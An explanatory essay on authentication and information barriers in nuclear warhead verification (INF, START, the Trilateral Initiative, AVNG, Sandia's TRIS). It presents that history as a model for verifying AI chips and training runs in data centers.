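# Authentication and information barriers in nuclear warhead verification as a model for AI chip verification

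## Why host and inspector must both trust the same device

Nuclear warhead verification means checking, under an arms-control agreement, that an object a country presents as a nuclear warhead really is one. The treaties between the United States and Russia did not require this because they limited deployed long-range weapons. Inspectors counted silos, submarines and bombers, each of which stood for an agreed number of warheads. Yan and Glaser point out in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* that future treaties may limit all warheads, including short-range ones and those in storage. Stored warheads can't be tallied by counting missiles or bombers, so inspectors would have to examine the warheads themselves.

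Under such a treaty, the host, whose warheads are being inspected, presents a sealed container and declares that it holds a warhead. The inspector, who checks the declaration, may not open the container and is not given drawings or an exact weight. *The role of non-nuclear weapons states in a disarmament regime* (Heireng and Enger, 2010) traces these limits partly to national secrecy. States with nuclear weapons keep secret which isotopes a warhead contains, how much fissile material (the plutonium or uranium that sustains the chain reaction) it holds, and how that material is arranged. The limits also come from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Article I forbids the recognised nuclear-weapon states to help any other state acquire a nuclear weapon, and Article II forbids those other states to receive or make one. An inspector from Norway who learned how a British warhead works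 could therefore put both governments in breach. Between two nuclear-armed states, proliferation is less of a concern, but most of the secrecy remains.

Plutonium and uranium give off gamma rays and neutrons, which a detector outside the container can often pick up. Each isotope emits gamma rays at its own set of energies, so a spectrum (the number of gamma rays counted at each energy) shows which isotopes are present. The United Kingdom's *Verification of nuclear disarmament* (2003) describes three years of radiation measurements on British warheads, including Trident warheads then in service. Such measurements are promising for warhead confirmation, which means checking that the object is what the host says it is, but they can also reveal secret design information. Heireng and Enger note that an observer with the complete spectrum could estimate the weapon's isotopes, shape and weight,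 and could learn something about the materials packed around the fissile core. The British government withheld its detailed conclusions because so much of the underlying design information was secret.

### The information barrier

Inspectors use the same kinds of instrument on nuclear waste and spent reactor fuel without trouble, because both parties can look at the output. Measurements of a warhead are secret, so the inspector cannot be allowed to see them. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012), a paper from the US weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, describes the usual remedy, which is an information barrier. This is a combination of hardware, software and procedures that takes in the secret measurement data and releases only an agreed result, such as pass or fail.

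*Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control* (Kouzes and Fuller, 2001), a paper from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes a generic monitoring system. The container stands next to a gamma-ray detector and a set of neutron counters. Electronics inside a shielded enclosure work out the properties of the material, compare them with values the two parties agreed beforehand, and switch on a green light for a pass or a red light for a failure. The shielding keeps stray signals in and remote-control signals out. If somebody opens the enclosure while a secret item is present, a watchdog circuit shuts the system down and erases the data. In secure mode the system shows only the lights, but the parties can also run it in an open mode that displays all the numbers when they test it on unclassified radioactive sources.

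The host and the inspector each have their own reason to distrust the device. The host needs certification, the process by which it becomes confident that the device will not leak secrets. MacArthur and colleagues narrow a broad definition from a US federal computer-security standard to require that nothing sensitive about the warhead or the building around it gets out during the visit. Secrets can leak through the display or through a side channel, an unintended path such as radio emissions, sound or the timing of a signal.

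The inspector needs authentication, the process of gaining confidence that the device reports the truth. Both laboratories' papers use the wording of a 2001 US government task force, which asked for "appropriate confidence" that the reported information reflects the true state of the item. Kouzes and Fuller break this into four requirements. The design must be correct, the builders must have followed it, the finished device must work as designed, and it must contain no hidden feature that lets the wrong material through. Engineers call such a feature a hidden switch. For example, a device could measure accurately until an operator presses two buttons in an unusual order, then show green for anything. Ordinary testing will not find the switch, because the tester does not know the trigger.

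The word "authentication" causes confusion. The British government and Yan and Glaser apply it to warheads, while Kouzes and Fuller note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has typically applied it to data. Tolk's *Authentication in Arms Control* (2015) covers both the equipment and the assurance that its data are unaltered. From here on, "authentication" refers to equipment, and checking a warhead is called "warhead confirmation."

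### Who has the device last

Suppose the host builds and certifies a measuring device, and the inspector then takes it home for a month, pulls it apart, finds nothing wrong and returns it. The host has to assume that the device may now contain a transmitter or an extra memory chip, so its certification is worthless, and the host asks to check the device again in private. After that check, the inspector has to assume that the device may contain a hidden switch, so the inspector's work is worthless too. Each party wants to be the last to examine the device in private, but they "can't both have it last", in the words of the slides for the talk by MacArthur and colleagues.

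Traditionally, the party driving the agreement has decided in its own favour who supplies the equipment. In most IAEA inspections, the inspecting side designs and builds it, and the host can certify it. For secret items, Kouzes and Fuller expected the host to supply and operate the equipment while the inspector watched without touching it. That protects the secrets well, but the inspector has to rely on a machine made and run by the party under inspection.

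Besides the conflict over possession, the information barrier itself makes the device hard to check. An experienced user of an ordinary instrument can spot a fault in the data, such as a missing peak or drifting calibration, but behind an information barrier the inspector sees only a light. MacArthur and colleagues observe that the better a barrier protects the host's secrets, the better it also hides anything that could confirm the declaration. Testing the device on known material is of limited help, because a realistic test needs kilograms of plutonium, which belong to the host and stay in the host's building. The Los Alamos team found it hard to conceive of a way to put a test item into the device without the host knowing which item it was, and a host that knows the device is being tested can leave its hidden switch off.

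The host and inspector largely agree on how the device should be designed. Both want few parts, open documentation and no functions beyond the task, and neither will accept a "black box" from the other, meaning any element it does not fully understand. Kouzes and Fuller suggest that an older processor may be preferable to a faster new one with unneeded features, since each extra feature is something else to examine. The parties differ in emphasis. The host cares most that a broken device releases nothing and that no secrets remain in it when the power is off. The inspector cares most about access, because the device sits in the host's building between visits. MacArthur and colleagues therefore keep the design shared and address the problem of who holds the device by having the host certify several copies and the inspector pick among them at random.

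The host also demands total confidence in certification, while the inspector asks for only "appropriate" confidence in authentication. The Los Alamos paper answers this imbalance by arguing that the roles reverse at the next visit, which discourages a host from abusing its position, and that either party can veto a design. The veto argument seems sound. The role-reversal argument works for Washington and Moscow but doesn't help an inspector from a country without warheads, which will never be a host. The paper also assumes that both parties are committed to the agreement and sets the other case aside. This is a large assumption, because a hidden switch is useful only to a host that intends to cheat.

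### Attributes and templates

There are two established ways to decide what a red or green light means. In the attribute method, the device tests the object against agreed properties. A Russian-built system that Yan and Glaser describe checked whether plutonium was present, whether there was more than 2 kilograms of it, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, a sign of weapons-grade material. A container with 3.4 kilograms at a ratio of 0.06 would pass all three tests and turn the light green. The inspector would learn that the mass is above 2 kilograms and the ratio below 0.1, but couldn't tell 3.4 kilograms from 5. If the container held 1.6 kilograms, the light would turn red.

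The weakness is that a plain lump of 3.4 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium also gets a green light. Kane, Lemley and colleagues (2000), in *On Attributes and Templates for Identification of Nuclear Weapons in Arms Control*, argue that this is hard to fix. The parties have to negotiate each threshold openly, so a threshold close to the real value would reveal a secret. Warhead designs also vary so much that a range wide enough to admit all of them will admit other objects too. Adding further attributes, such as the age of the plutonium or its symmetry inside the container, excludes some of these objects but not all. The six attributes on the list that Kane and colleagues examined all concern plutonium. Uranium is harder to check, partly because its low-energy gamma rays rarely escape the surrounding material.

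The template method needs no agreed values. The device records the radiation signature of a reference item (also called the "golden warhead") that both parties already accept as genuine, then compares later objects of the same type with that recording. Real systems can work with very little data. Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020) note in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* that one American system sorts the gamma rays into only 16 energy ranges, or bins. The invented example below uses four bins and equal measuring times.

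| Energy bin | Reference item | Container A | Container B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 counts | 980 | 980 |
| 2 | 640 | 655 | 655 |
| 3 | 250 | 244 | 360 |
| 4 | 90 | 93 | 93 |
| Score | | 0.5 | 20 |

Radioactive decay is random, so two measurements of the same object rarely agree exactly. To allow for this, the device squares the difference between object and reference in each bin, then divides by the sum of the two counts, which is roughly the squared difference that chance alone would produce. It adds the four results to get a score. With four bins, a genuine item scores above 13.3 about one time in a hundred, so the parties might set the limit there. Container A passes easily. Container B fails because of the surplus in its third bin, but the inspector sees only a red light and doesn't learn what caused it.

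Because the reference values never leave the barrier, a template comparison can be far stricter than any threshold the parties could negotiate openly. Kane and colleagues add that a template can include the dimensions of components, which no government would write into a list of attributes. Yan and Glaser report a general view that templates are harder to cheat and suit large numbers of identical items, while attributes suit a mixed collection. Kane and colleagues propose combining the two methods, with a quick attribute check on some items and templates to resolve anomalies.

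Using a template creates a storage problem. The recording contains design secrets, so the inspector may not keep it, but if the host keeps it alone, the host can change it. Kane and colleagues suggest "dual key" storage, which neither party can open without the other. A cryptographic commitment could also help. The host would compute a short value, usually a hash (the output of a one-way mathematical function), from the recording plus a random number, and give that value to the inspector in advance. The value reveals nothing about the recording, but it no longer matches if anyone later alters the recording.

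### The first reference item

A template comparison shows only that two objects are alike, so if the reference item is a fake, every matching fake will pass. Yan and Glaser call establishing an authentic reference item, or "golden warhead", the most fundamental challenge of the template method. Heireng and Enger describe a broader "initialisation problem", in which an inspector may follow an object through the whole dismantlement process and still not know whether it was a real weapon at the start.

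One way to get an authentic reference is to choose it from a place where a fake would disadvantage the host. Inspectors could pick a warhead at random from those on deployed missiles, on the presumption that a country keeps at least some working weapons there. In a similar approach from the British paper of 2003, inspectors tag an item as it comes off a submarine returning from patrol and track it from then on. Alternatively, Kane and colleagues suggest that the parties measure many items of one declared type in a depot and derive the reference statistically. This looks weaker because it would expose a few fakes among many real warheads, but a depot full of identical fakes would still yield a consistent template.

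Heireng and Enger also consider having inspectors verify the removal of weapons-grade material rather than of warheads. If the host gives up enough material for one weapon, and inspectors see it go into monitored storage, the host's capacity has fallen by one weapon whatever form the material was in. An attribute measurement is enough to verify this. However, inspectors can no longer confirm that a warhead has been eliminated, which matters if the treaty limits warheads.

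All of these solutions depend on maintaining chain of custody after the first measurement, which means having unbroken evidence that nobody has swapped or altered an object or device since the last check. The warhead needs it on the way from the missile to the dismantlement hall, and the measuring device needs it between visits. The usual tools are tags, seals and the tamper-indicating enclosure, a case that shows visible or measurable signs if anyone has opened or pierced it. These tools reveal tampering rather than prevent it, so the inspector knows when to authenticate the device again. Kouzes and Fuller recommend pointing a camera at the sealed enclosure, because an intruder then has to defeat the seal and the video at the same time. Even so, MacArthur and colleagues consider it extremely difficult for an inspector to maintain chain of custody inside a host's facility.

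### The same demand in a data center

Advanced AI systems need very large numbers of specialised chips in data centers, so a government could start with the chips when checking another's promises about AI. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says such checks might cover how many chips are in use and where, the properties of a training run (the computation that produces a model), and whether a developer followed a declared safety procedure. A monitoring device would report which computations ran and how large they were. The host might declare, for example, that no training run in a certain building exceeded an agreed number of arithmetic operations, and the device would give a yes-or-no result, much as an attribute system does for plutonium.

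The host would be the company that runs the data center or the state where it is located. The inspector would be a rival state or an international body. AI papers often call the host the "prover" and the inspector the "verifier". The secrets are the model's weights, the training data and customer records. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. The pass-or-fail answer may also be sensitive, since the Board warns that even a data center's location or capacity can reveal strategic information.

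The Board writes that equipment used between rivals would have to detect tampering, and that several countries would have to audit it for secret backdoors, the counterpart of the hidden switch. Proposals range from monitors inside the chips to meters on the cables between them. Some, like a few designs for warhead verification, rely on zero-knowledge proofs, which convince the inspector that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The Board found no consensus that such hardware can work between states. The experts' estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

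### The position in late 2026

Warhead inspectors currently have no US–Russian treaty to work under. New START, which limited the two countries' strategic weapons, ended on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026) noted in *(Just Like) New START is Over* that the two countries had no bilateral limit on these weapons for the first time in decades. Six months after the treaty ended, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that no dialogue was under way. On 19 November, the American, Russian and Chinese presidents announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their joint statement set out no steps toward limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

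The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no monitoring devices. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither government had explained how the pledge would work.

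## From inspectors' own neutron detectors to host-built measurement systems

Under three arms-control treaties, inspectors relied on radiation measurements without an information barrier. They usually brought their own detectors, and both parties saw the readings. In the 1990s the United States and Russia began planning to measure plutonium from dismantled weapons. The plutonium's mass and composition were secret, and the host supplied the measurement equipment.

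### Neutron counts under INF, START and New START

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union planned to convert some bases for one of these missiles, the three-warhead SS-20, to the SS-25. The SS-25 carried a single warhead, and its longer range put it outside the treaty. American negotiators feared that a sealed SS-25 canister might hold an SS-20. *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, by the Federation of American Scientists, describes how neutron measurements were used to tell the two apart. In the summer of 1989 a US team measured the fast neutrons outside canisters of both types, and Soviet escorts confirmed the figures on site. Inspectors then compared readings from later canisters with these benchmarks. A missile passed if the readings differed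 by no more than 50 percent; otherwise the host had to open the canister. Inspectors could also have one canister opened at random, whatever the readings.

In effect, the two sides did a template comparison in full view of each other, with live warheads inside the canisters. They could do this openly because the measurement only had to distinguish one warhead from three. The margin of 50 percent suggests that this required little precision.

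Inspections under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 used similar detectors, mostly to show that an object was not nuclear. The treaty's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission specified sets with two neutron detectors designed at Sandia National Laboratories. In each detector, polyethylene slowed the neutrons so that helium-3 gas could capture them. One count took about 150 seconds.

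The inspecting party supplied these sets, and the host had several chances to examine them. Under the U.S. Department of State's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment*, the inspecting party first handed over one of each item for the host to buy or study, and the host had 30 days to accept or refuse the model. The sets for inspections then went to the airport where inspectors entered the country, and the host could partly disassemble them there as long as it damaged nothing and the inspecting party was present. Afterwards the sets stayed in tamper-proof containers that the inspecting party provided. On arrival, inspectors checked the containers and tested a detector with a small neutron source to confirm that its sensitivity was within 15 percent of the laboratory value. The host could therefore study a spare in private but never had private access to an unsealed detector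 that would take the readings, which avoided most of the dispute over who has the device last.

START also accounted for shielding, since a cruise missile container might block neutrons from a warhead inside it. The escort placed a neutron source inside the closed container, took a count, and repeated the count at the same distance without the container. If less than half of the signal came through the container, the parties recorded this in the inspection report.

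New START, in force from 2011, let each side make up to ten short-notice inspections a year at bases with deployed launchers. As the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) explains, the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. Sometimes the host said that an object on the front of the missile was not a warhead. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* gave the host the right to demonstrate this with a neutron detector, in the following steps.

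1. The host's escort takes two background counts at least 50 metres from the front of the missile and averages them.
2. The parties add four times the square root of that average and round up. With an average of 100 counts, the comparison number is 100 + 40 = 140.
3. Inspectors choose a point on the object. The escort places the detector 7 centimetres to 2 metres away and takes two more counts.
4. If the average of these is 140 or less, the object "is, in fact, a non-nuclear object". If it is higher, the parties record that fact.

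The factor of four guards against false alarms. Chance makes a count vary by about its square root, and the difference between two averages, each from two counts, also typically varies by the square root of the background. A harmless object would therefore fail only if its reading exceeded the expected value by four standard deviations, which happens roughly once in 30,000 measurements.

These counts raised little concern about secrecy. The detector adds up neutrons without recording their energies, so it produces no spectrum that could reveal a design. If the host's declaration is true, the count shows only background radiation, so a high count reveals something the host had no right to conceal. The host could also shield the real warheads or move them at least 50 metres away, out of the inspectors' sight, while the inspectors watched or sealed the exits to prevent a swap. The method can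 miss highly enriched uranium, which emits very few neutrons.

*Warhead Confirmation* (MacArthur, 2014) contrasts New START measurements, which confirmed that nothing nuclear was present, with a future treaty limiting all warheads, which may require inspectors to confirm that a warhead is present. A neutron count above background would not be enough to confirm a warhead, because any lump of plutonium produces one, and more detailed measurements would need an information barrier.

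### The Trilateral Initiative

Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York had been working on this problem since the late 1980s. Its CIVET system (Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology) took a detailed gamma-ray spectrum and passed it to a computer that reported only an agreed result. In September 1996, Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, launched the Trilateral Initiative with the United States and Russia, which was the first attempt to turn this kind of information barrier into an international inspection system (Anderson, Beach and colleagues, *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement*, 2012).

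The aim was for the IAEA to monitor plutonium that the two countries no longer needed for weapons, including pieces whose shapes were still secret. According to *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems* (White, 2012), this meant settling legal and financial terms as well as building equipment. Specialists from all three parties agreed to test three attributes of the plutonium (presence, isotopic ratio and mass) but did not settle on a mass threshold.

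The barrier developed over several demonstrations. *Attribute Measurement Systems Prototypes and Equipment in the United States* (Langner, Landry and colleagues, 2001) reports that the version shown at Livermore in December 1997 consisted entirely of software. The specialists decided they needed something more robust, and the prototype shown at Los Alamos in June 1999 put the detectors and computers in shielded enclosures.

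In *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001) set out the design that followed. Push-buttons and sensors were the only inputs. The computers had no hard drives, ran programs from read-only memory, and kept secret data only in memory that empties when the power goes off. A one-way data barrier protected each line out of the system, and a watchdog circuit controlled the power supply.

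The most useful feature for an inspector was the separation between security and measurement. Only the security circuits received a signal showing whether the system was in open or secure mode. Without that signal, the measuring computers should process an unclassified test sample exactly as they process a secret item, so correct results on the sample are evidence that results on the secret item are correct too. This reasoning holds only if the builder followed the design, since a single undeclared wire between the two parts would defeat it.

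Test samples posed another problem, because inspectors normally calibrate an instrument with samples from the stock they are checking, after verifying them independently. They couldn't do that with classified plutonium, and the available unclassified samples might be quite unlike it. The American laboratories therefore worked on an electronic pulser that imitates the signals from a detector, so that an inspector could test the system without the host's plutonium. The version they showed in November 2000 could not produce pulses fast enough to simulate a large mass of plutonium.

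The prototypes also developed intermittent faults that appeared in secure mode but not in open mode, where the engineers could have seen what was wrong, and tracking them down took a lot of time. The specialists considered letting the host read error codes on a private display in secure mode, with a one-way barrier to assure the inspector that the host was not altering anything. An inspector could reasonably be wary of that, since it adds a host-only connection to a machine already in the host's building.

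The Initiative ended in 2002. The three parties declared the working group's task complete, but neither government signed the verification agreement the group had drafted, and the IAEA never used the system on secret plutonium. The reasons were probably more political than technical. Both countries had changed presidents since the Initiative began, and their laboratories kept building the instrument for another seven years under a separate agreement. Even so, the specialists had not yet shown how an IAEA inspector would authenticate the instrument.

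### Six attributes and a weapon component

While the Trilateral talks continued, the United States was helping pay for a storage facility at Mayak in Russia. The facility would hold up to 34 tons of weapons-grade plutonium, and Congress wanted assurance that the plutonium came from dismantled weapons (Avens, Doyle and Mullen, 2001, *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration*). Three American laboratories built an attribute measurement system with an information barrier and invited Russian officials to watch it measure a piece of an American weapon.

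In the system White describes, a neutron counter large enough to take a 30-gallon drum and two high-purity germanium detectors, which can separate gamma rays of very similar energies, measured the container. In front of each germanium detector, a mechanical iris opened or closed to keep the gamma-ray count rate steady regardless of the source's strength. Each analyser had its own small computer, which ran MS-DOS from a program that would roughly fill a floppy disk and handled only that analyser's measurement. Another computer, called the computational block, combined the results, compared them with the thresholds and sent yes-or-no answers through a data barrier to the lights. The measurement took about an hour.

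| Attribute | What the system looked at | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium present | Gamma-ray peaks characteristic of plutonium | Five standard deviations |
| Weapons-grade | Ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 | Below 0.1 |
| Mass | Neutrons, combined with the isotopic ratio | Above 500 grams |
| Age | Time since chemical separation | 1 January 1997, dividing "old" from "new" |
| Not an oxide | Neutrons, and a gamma ray at 871 keV | Oxide only if both signs appear |
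| Symmetry | Neutrons reaching eight banks of counters | No bank more than 15 percent from the average |

Mass was the hardest to obtain, because no single detector could measure it. Plutonium-240 nuclei split spontaneously, and each split releases several neutrons almost at once, while reactions that don't split nuclei release them one at a time. The counter therefore recorded how often neutrons arrived singly, in pairs and in threes. These three rates determine three unknowns: how many spontaneous splits occur, how many further splits their neutrons cause in the plutonium, and how many neutrons come from other reactions. The first unknown gives the mass of plutonium-240, and the isotope ratio from the gamma-ray data converts this into the total plutonium mass. For example, if the counter finds 200 grams of plutonium-240 and the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is 0.06, then plutonium-240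 makes up about 5.7 percent of the material, ignoring minor isotopes, and the container holds about 3.5 kilograms of plutonium. The computational block would report only that the mass is above 500 grams.

The laboratories chose 500 grams because the US government had already declassified the fact that all its plutonium pits (the plutonium cores of warheads) contain at least that much. A threshold this low has the weakness that Kane and colleagues identified in attributes.

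The Russian delegation came to Los Alamos for a meeting on 14–17 August 2000, and Avens, Doyle and Mullen date the main demonstration to 16 August. The operators calibrated the system and then measured two unclassified samples in open mode, which displayed the data. One was a lopsided array of fuel-grade plutonium plates, which contain too much plutonium-240 for weapons, and the other was 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide. The operators then switched to secure mode and measured the pit, and the lights showed that it had its declared characteristics. The Russians chose the oxide to be measured again, this time in secure mode, to see whether the lights showed the same results as before. Finally, the operators demonstrated the watchdog, and the visitors could approach the equipment and question the engineers.

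*Arms Control, Disarmament Verification and Authentication* (Nicholas, MacArthur and Budlong Sylvester) calls this the only measurement of its kind ever performed. *Proposed Attribute Measurement System (AMS) with Information Barrier for the Mayak/PPIA Demonstration* (MacArthur, 1999) lists two goals. The first was to show that a system could measure a secret component without revealing secrets. This measurement met that goal, using a system that American officials had certified for the purpose. The second goal was to convince the Russians that an inspecting party could fully authenticate the system.

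### The green LED

The Russian visitors seem not to have been convinced. In Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads*, Alexander Glaser says one of them remarked that the test proved only that the Americans had a green LED connected to a battery. The remark is second-hand, and Glaser dates the visit only to the early 2000s, but his description fits the Los Alamos demonstration.

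The remark expresses a doubt about authentication, not about leaks or whether germanium detectors can identify plutonium. The visitor had no evidence that the light depended on the detectors when the secret object was in place. Glaser explains that a party that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can design the machine to show green whenever that party wants.

Taken literally, the remark is unfair. The fuel-grade plates were asymmetric and had the wrong isotopic ratio, and the other sample was an oxide, so a working system had to show red lights for both. A lamp and a battery could not have done that, but a hidden switch could have. The American operators knew what was in the container at every stage, including the repeat measurement, so they could have let the machine measure the samples normally and forced green lights for the pit. The Russians could not rule this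 out from what they saw outside the barrier.

Livermore's paper on the gamma-ray part of the system, *Gamma Ray Measurement Information Barriers for the FMTT Demonstration System*, describes the barrier as a prototype for demonstration only and leaves for later the creation of components that both governments could trust enough to certify.

### AVNG and joint development

The Russian-built system mentioned earlier, which tested for more than 2 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium, was called AVNG (Attribute Verification with Neutrons and Gamma Rays) and was the last product of the Trilateral work. According to *AVNG*, a Los Alamos bibliography, specialists from the United States, Russia and the IAEA took part in the initial design, and the United States paid for the final system. VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear weapons institute in the closed city of Sarov, did the detailed design, built the system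 and had it certified for use there.

According to *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010), the Americans contributed money and helped write the specifications. They also reviewed the design, the purchase of parts and the test results at joint meetings over several years, so they recognised every component when they finally saw it. The system had two computers. The control computer received signals from the door switches and the sensors that identified the container type. The measurement computer sent its results to the control computer but could receive nothing back, so that it would run identically in both modes.

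Russian facilities made four plutonium test sources of 1 to 3.5 kilograms, with isotopic ratios from 0.07 to 0.25. Another Russian institute measured their gamma rays, neutrons and heat output, sent the data to the United States for checking, and sealed the sources in storage containers. Grooves cut into the containers marked them as unclassified, which allowed the system to run in open mode.

*AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke et al., 2010) describes the three-day test in Sarov in June 2009. The machine stood in a secure area, and the American observers sat in a conference room elsewhere on the site with a telephone. Russian operators made the measurements each morning and filmed everything, and the Americans watched the video in the afternoon. To confirm that the video was genuine, the Americans handed over an unpredictable object each day, such as an airline baggage tag, which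 then appeared in the footage. They also telephoned requests to the operators, who at one point smiled and waved at the camera in response.

All the results were correct. The 3.5-kilogram source with a ratio of 0.07 turned all three lights green. The operators also measured 1-kilogram sources, which were too light to pass the mass test, and an "imitator" that gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. When the Americans asked for a calibration with an empty container, it failed, as it should. On the third day the operators filled in the groove on one container so that the system would treat it as secret, removed the external monitor and measured the container again in secure mode. They also opened a door to simulate an intrusion, and the system shut down.

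The baggage tag was good evidence that the film was new, and the seals were good evidence that the plutonium sources were the certified ones, but neither ruled out a hidden switch. The operators knew which source was in the machine, just as the Americans had known at Los Alamos, and the only secure-mode measurement in the demonstration was on a known, unclassified sample. Thron and colleagues acknowledge that authenticating such a system won't generally produce absolute confidence and that the parties have to build confidence in layers.

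Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, calls joint measurements on plutonium standards "not the ideal solution" for authentication, though they give the inspecting side some confidence. He still considers AVNG proof that adversaries can design a measurement system together. The specialists met twice a year in the early stages and held monthly conference calls. The work took so long that many of them left before it was finished, which caused further delays. Luke also blames budgets and policy makers for the slow progress. The task was unusually narrow because both sides had agreed on the three attributes and assumed that they needed an information barrier, so Russia did not have to analyse what each measurement might reveal. Luke doubts that the Americans could have taken part in a discussion of that.

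Luke assumes that the host will supply the equipment even when the design is joint, because it has to meet the safety and security rules of the host's building. New START suggests that this need not defeat verification. Its annex also allowed detectors supplied by the host, if both governments agreed. Inspectors could then have partly dismantled the detectors, put their own seals on the cases, tested them with a neutron source and checked with their own dosimeters that the source was real. Most importantly, they would have seen every count during the inspection. An information barrier removes that last check, so inspectors have to rely much more on examining the hardware. At Los Alamos, the Americans documented their system as though Russia would authenticate it, but the hardware never went through that examination.

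American laboratories next tried ordinary commercial parts, reasoning that neither party would have had a chance to tamper with parts bought blind from a third party. Los Alamos built such a system between 2005 and 2008. White reports that commercial parts made the system easier to build but harder to authenticate, because they had unneeded functions and closed designs. The system ran Windows XP and started from a disc holding about 400 megabytes, several hundred times as much as the floppy-sized programs from 2000.

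Nicholas and colleagues reviewed all of these systems. They marked measurement as "done", said a toolkit existed for protecting the host's secrets, and listed authentication as the main work still under way. The record supports them. The Los Alamos system measured a real pit without a reported leak, and AVNG showed that an inspecting side can help design a machine that the host builds. But the Americans at Sarov knew the drawings far better than the machine itself, and they had no independent way to confirm that the two matched.

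## The Trusted Radiation Identification System

Sandia National Laboratories, which had designed the START neutron detectors, built a portable instrument to address the problem of confirming that a machine matches its drawings. Its engineers put the processing of secret data inside a sealed steel can and gave inspectors ways to check that the can and its software matched a copy they had already examined.

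They first tried this in 1999 with an attribute system called TRADS. *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System* (Mitchell and Tolk, 2000) describes a single germanium detector on a cart that measured a complete warhead for ten minutes from a metre away. Plutonium absorbs much of its own radiation, so gamma rays alone don't give its mass. The software instead calculated the smallest mass that could have produced the spectrum. This was about 330 grams for a thin plate containing 375 grams of plutonium-239, but only 290 grams for a solid ball containing 2,230 grams. The parties would therefore have to set the threshold far below the real mass.

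A template comparison avoids this estimate. Since 1994, staff at Pantex, the American warhead assembly plant in Texas, had used a Sandia instrument that made such comparisons to confirm the identity of pits inside their containers. An arms control version demonstrated in 1997 had no protection against tampering and ran on a laptop, which is hard to inspect. The Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) of 2001 combined the template method with the steel can from TRADS. In *Trusted Radiation Identification System*, Seager, Mitchell and colleagues assume that the host will supply the equipment, because they rank protecting the host's secrets above the inspector's confidence.

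### Two computers and a steel plate

TRIS detects gamma rays with a sodium iodide crystal about 5 centimetres across, which gives off a flash of light for each gamma ray it absorbs. Sodium iodide separates energies much less finely than germanium but doesn't need cooling. A commercial multichannel analyser sorts the flashes by energy and sends the spectrum to the steel can, which Sandia calls the trusted processor.

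The can holds two physically identical computers. The "red" computer handles the secret data. The "black" computer communicates with the user through a hand-held unit with a small keypad and a four-line display. A steel plate almost a centimetre thick separates them, blocking radio signals and carrying away heat. The computers exchange data through pinholes in the plate, using three pairs of light emitters and sensors.

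The black computer's only job is to separate the user from the secrets, so that no single failure can release anything. When the user presses a key, the black computer sends the red computer an integer code that selects a function. The red computer returns another integer code, and the black computer displays the fixed message stored under that number. If a fault made the red computer send out the spectrum, the black computer would have no stored message to match it.

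Seager and colleagues list three exceptions, all before the red computer holds any secret data. The computers exchange a key and a result when the inspector checks the software, and a public key crosses the plate once in each direction at different stages. The random numbers used to create that key must also cross, although Seager and colleagues don't list them.

Both computers store their programs on chips that cannot be reprogrammed while inside the can. The red computer holds secret data only in memory that is erased when the power goes off. Sandia also replaced the backup battery in the commercial analyser with a resistor, so that the analyser loses its spectra when the power goes off too.

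### Checking the can and its software

An inspection starts with a scan of the steel can. A scanner moves a probe over the surface and induces small electric currents, called eddy currents, whose strength depends on the metal's structure. Molten steel solidifies into a random pattern of crystals, so each can's welds have their own signature. The inspector compares the new scan with the original, which takes about ten minutes. A match shows that this is the same can and that nobody has pierced it. *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)* (Seager, 2007) presents scans of a test can after engineers drilled holes of 1.6 to 4.8 millimetres and plugged or welded them shut. At the time, Sandia was still studying why repeated scans of a single can gave different results, a variation that affects how small a repair an inspector can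 recognise.

An intruder could also get in through a connector. To detect this, Sandia put a circuit board inside each end of the can, with a continuous conducting line a quarter of a millimetre wide winding across both faces. The lines on each face cover the gaps on the other, so a drill would break a line. The processor tests the lines whenever it starts.

Inspectors check the TRIS software with a keyed hash, which mixes a number they choose into the calculation. An ordinary hash would be useless because a compromised computer would display the value the inspector expects, as Tolk (2007) explains in *Cryptography for Information Barriers*.

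1. The inspector picks a random key and enters it into an identical processor whose software is known to be correct. This gives one hash value for the red computer and one for the black.
2. At the host's site, the inspector types the same key into the machine under inspection.
3. Each computer hashes its start-up code, operating system and application programs with that key.
4. Both values must match the earlier ones exactly.

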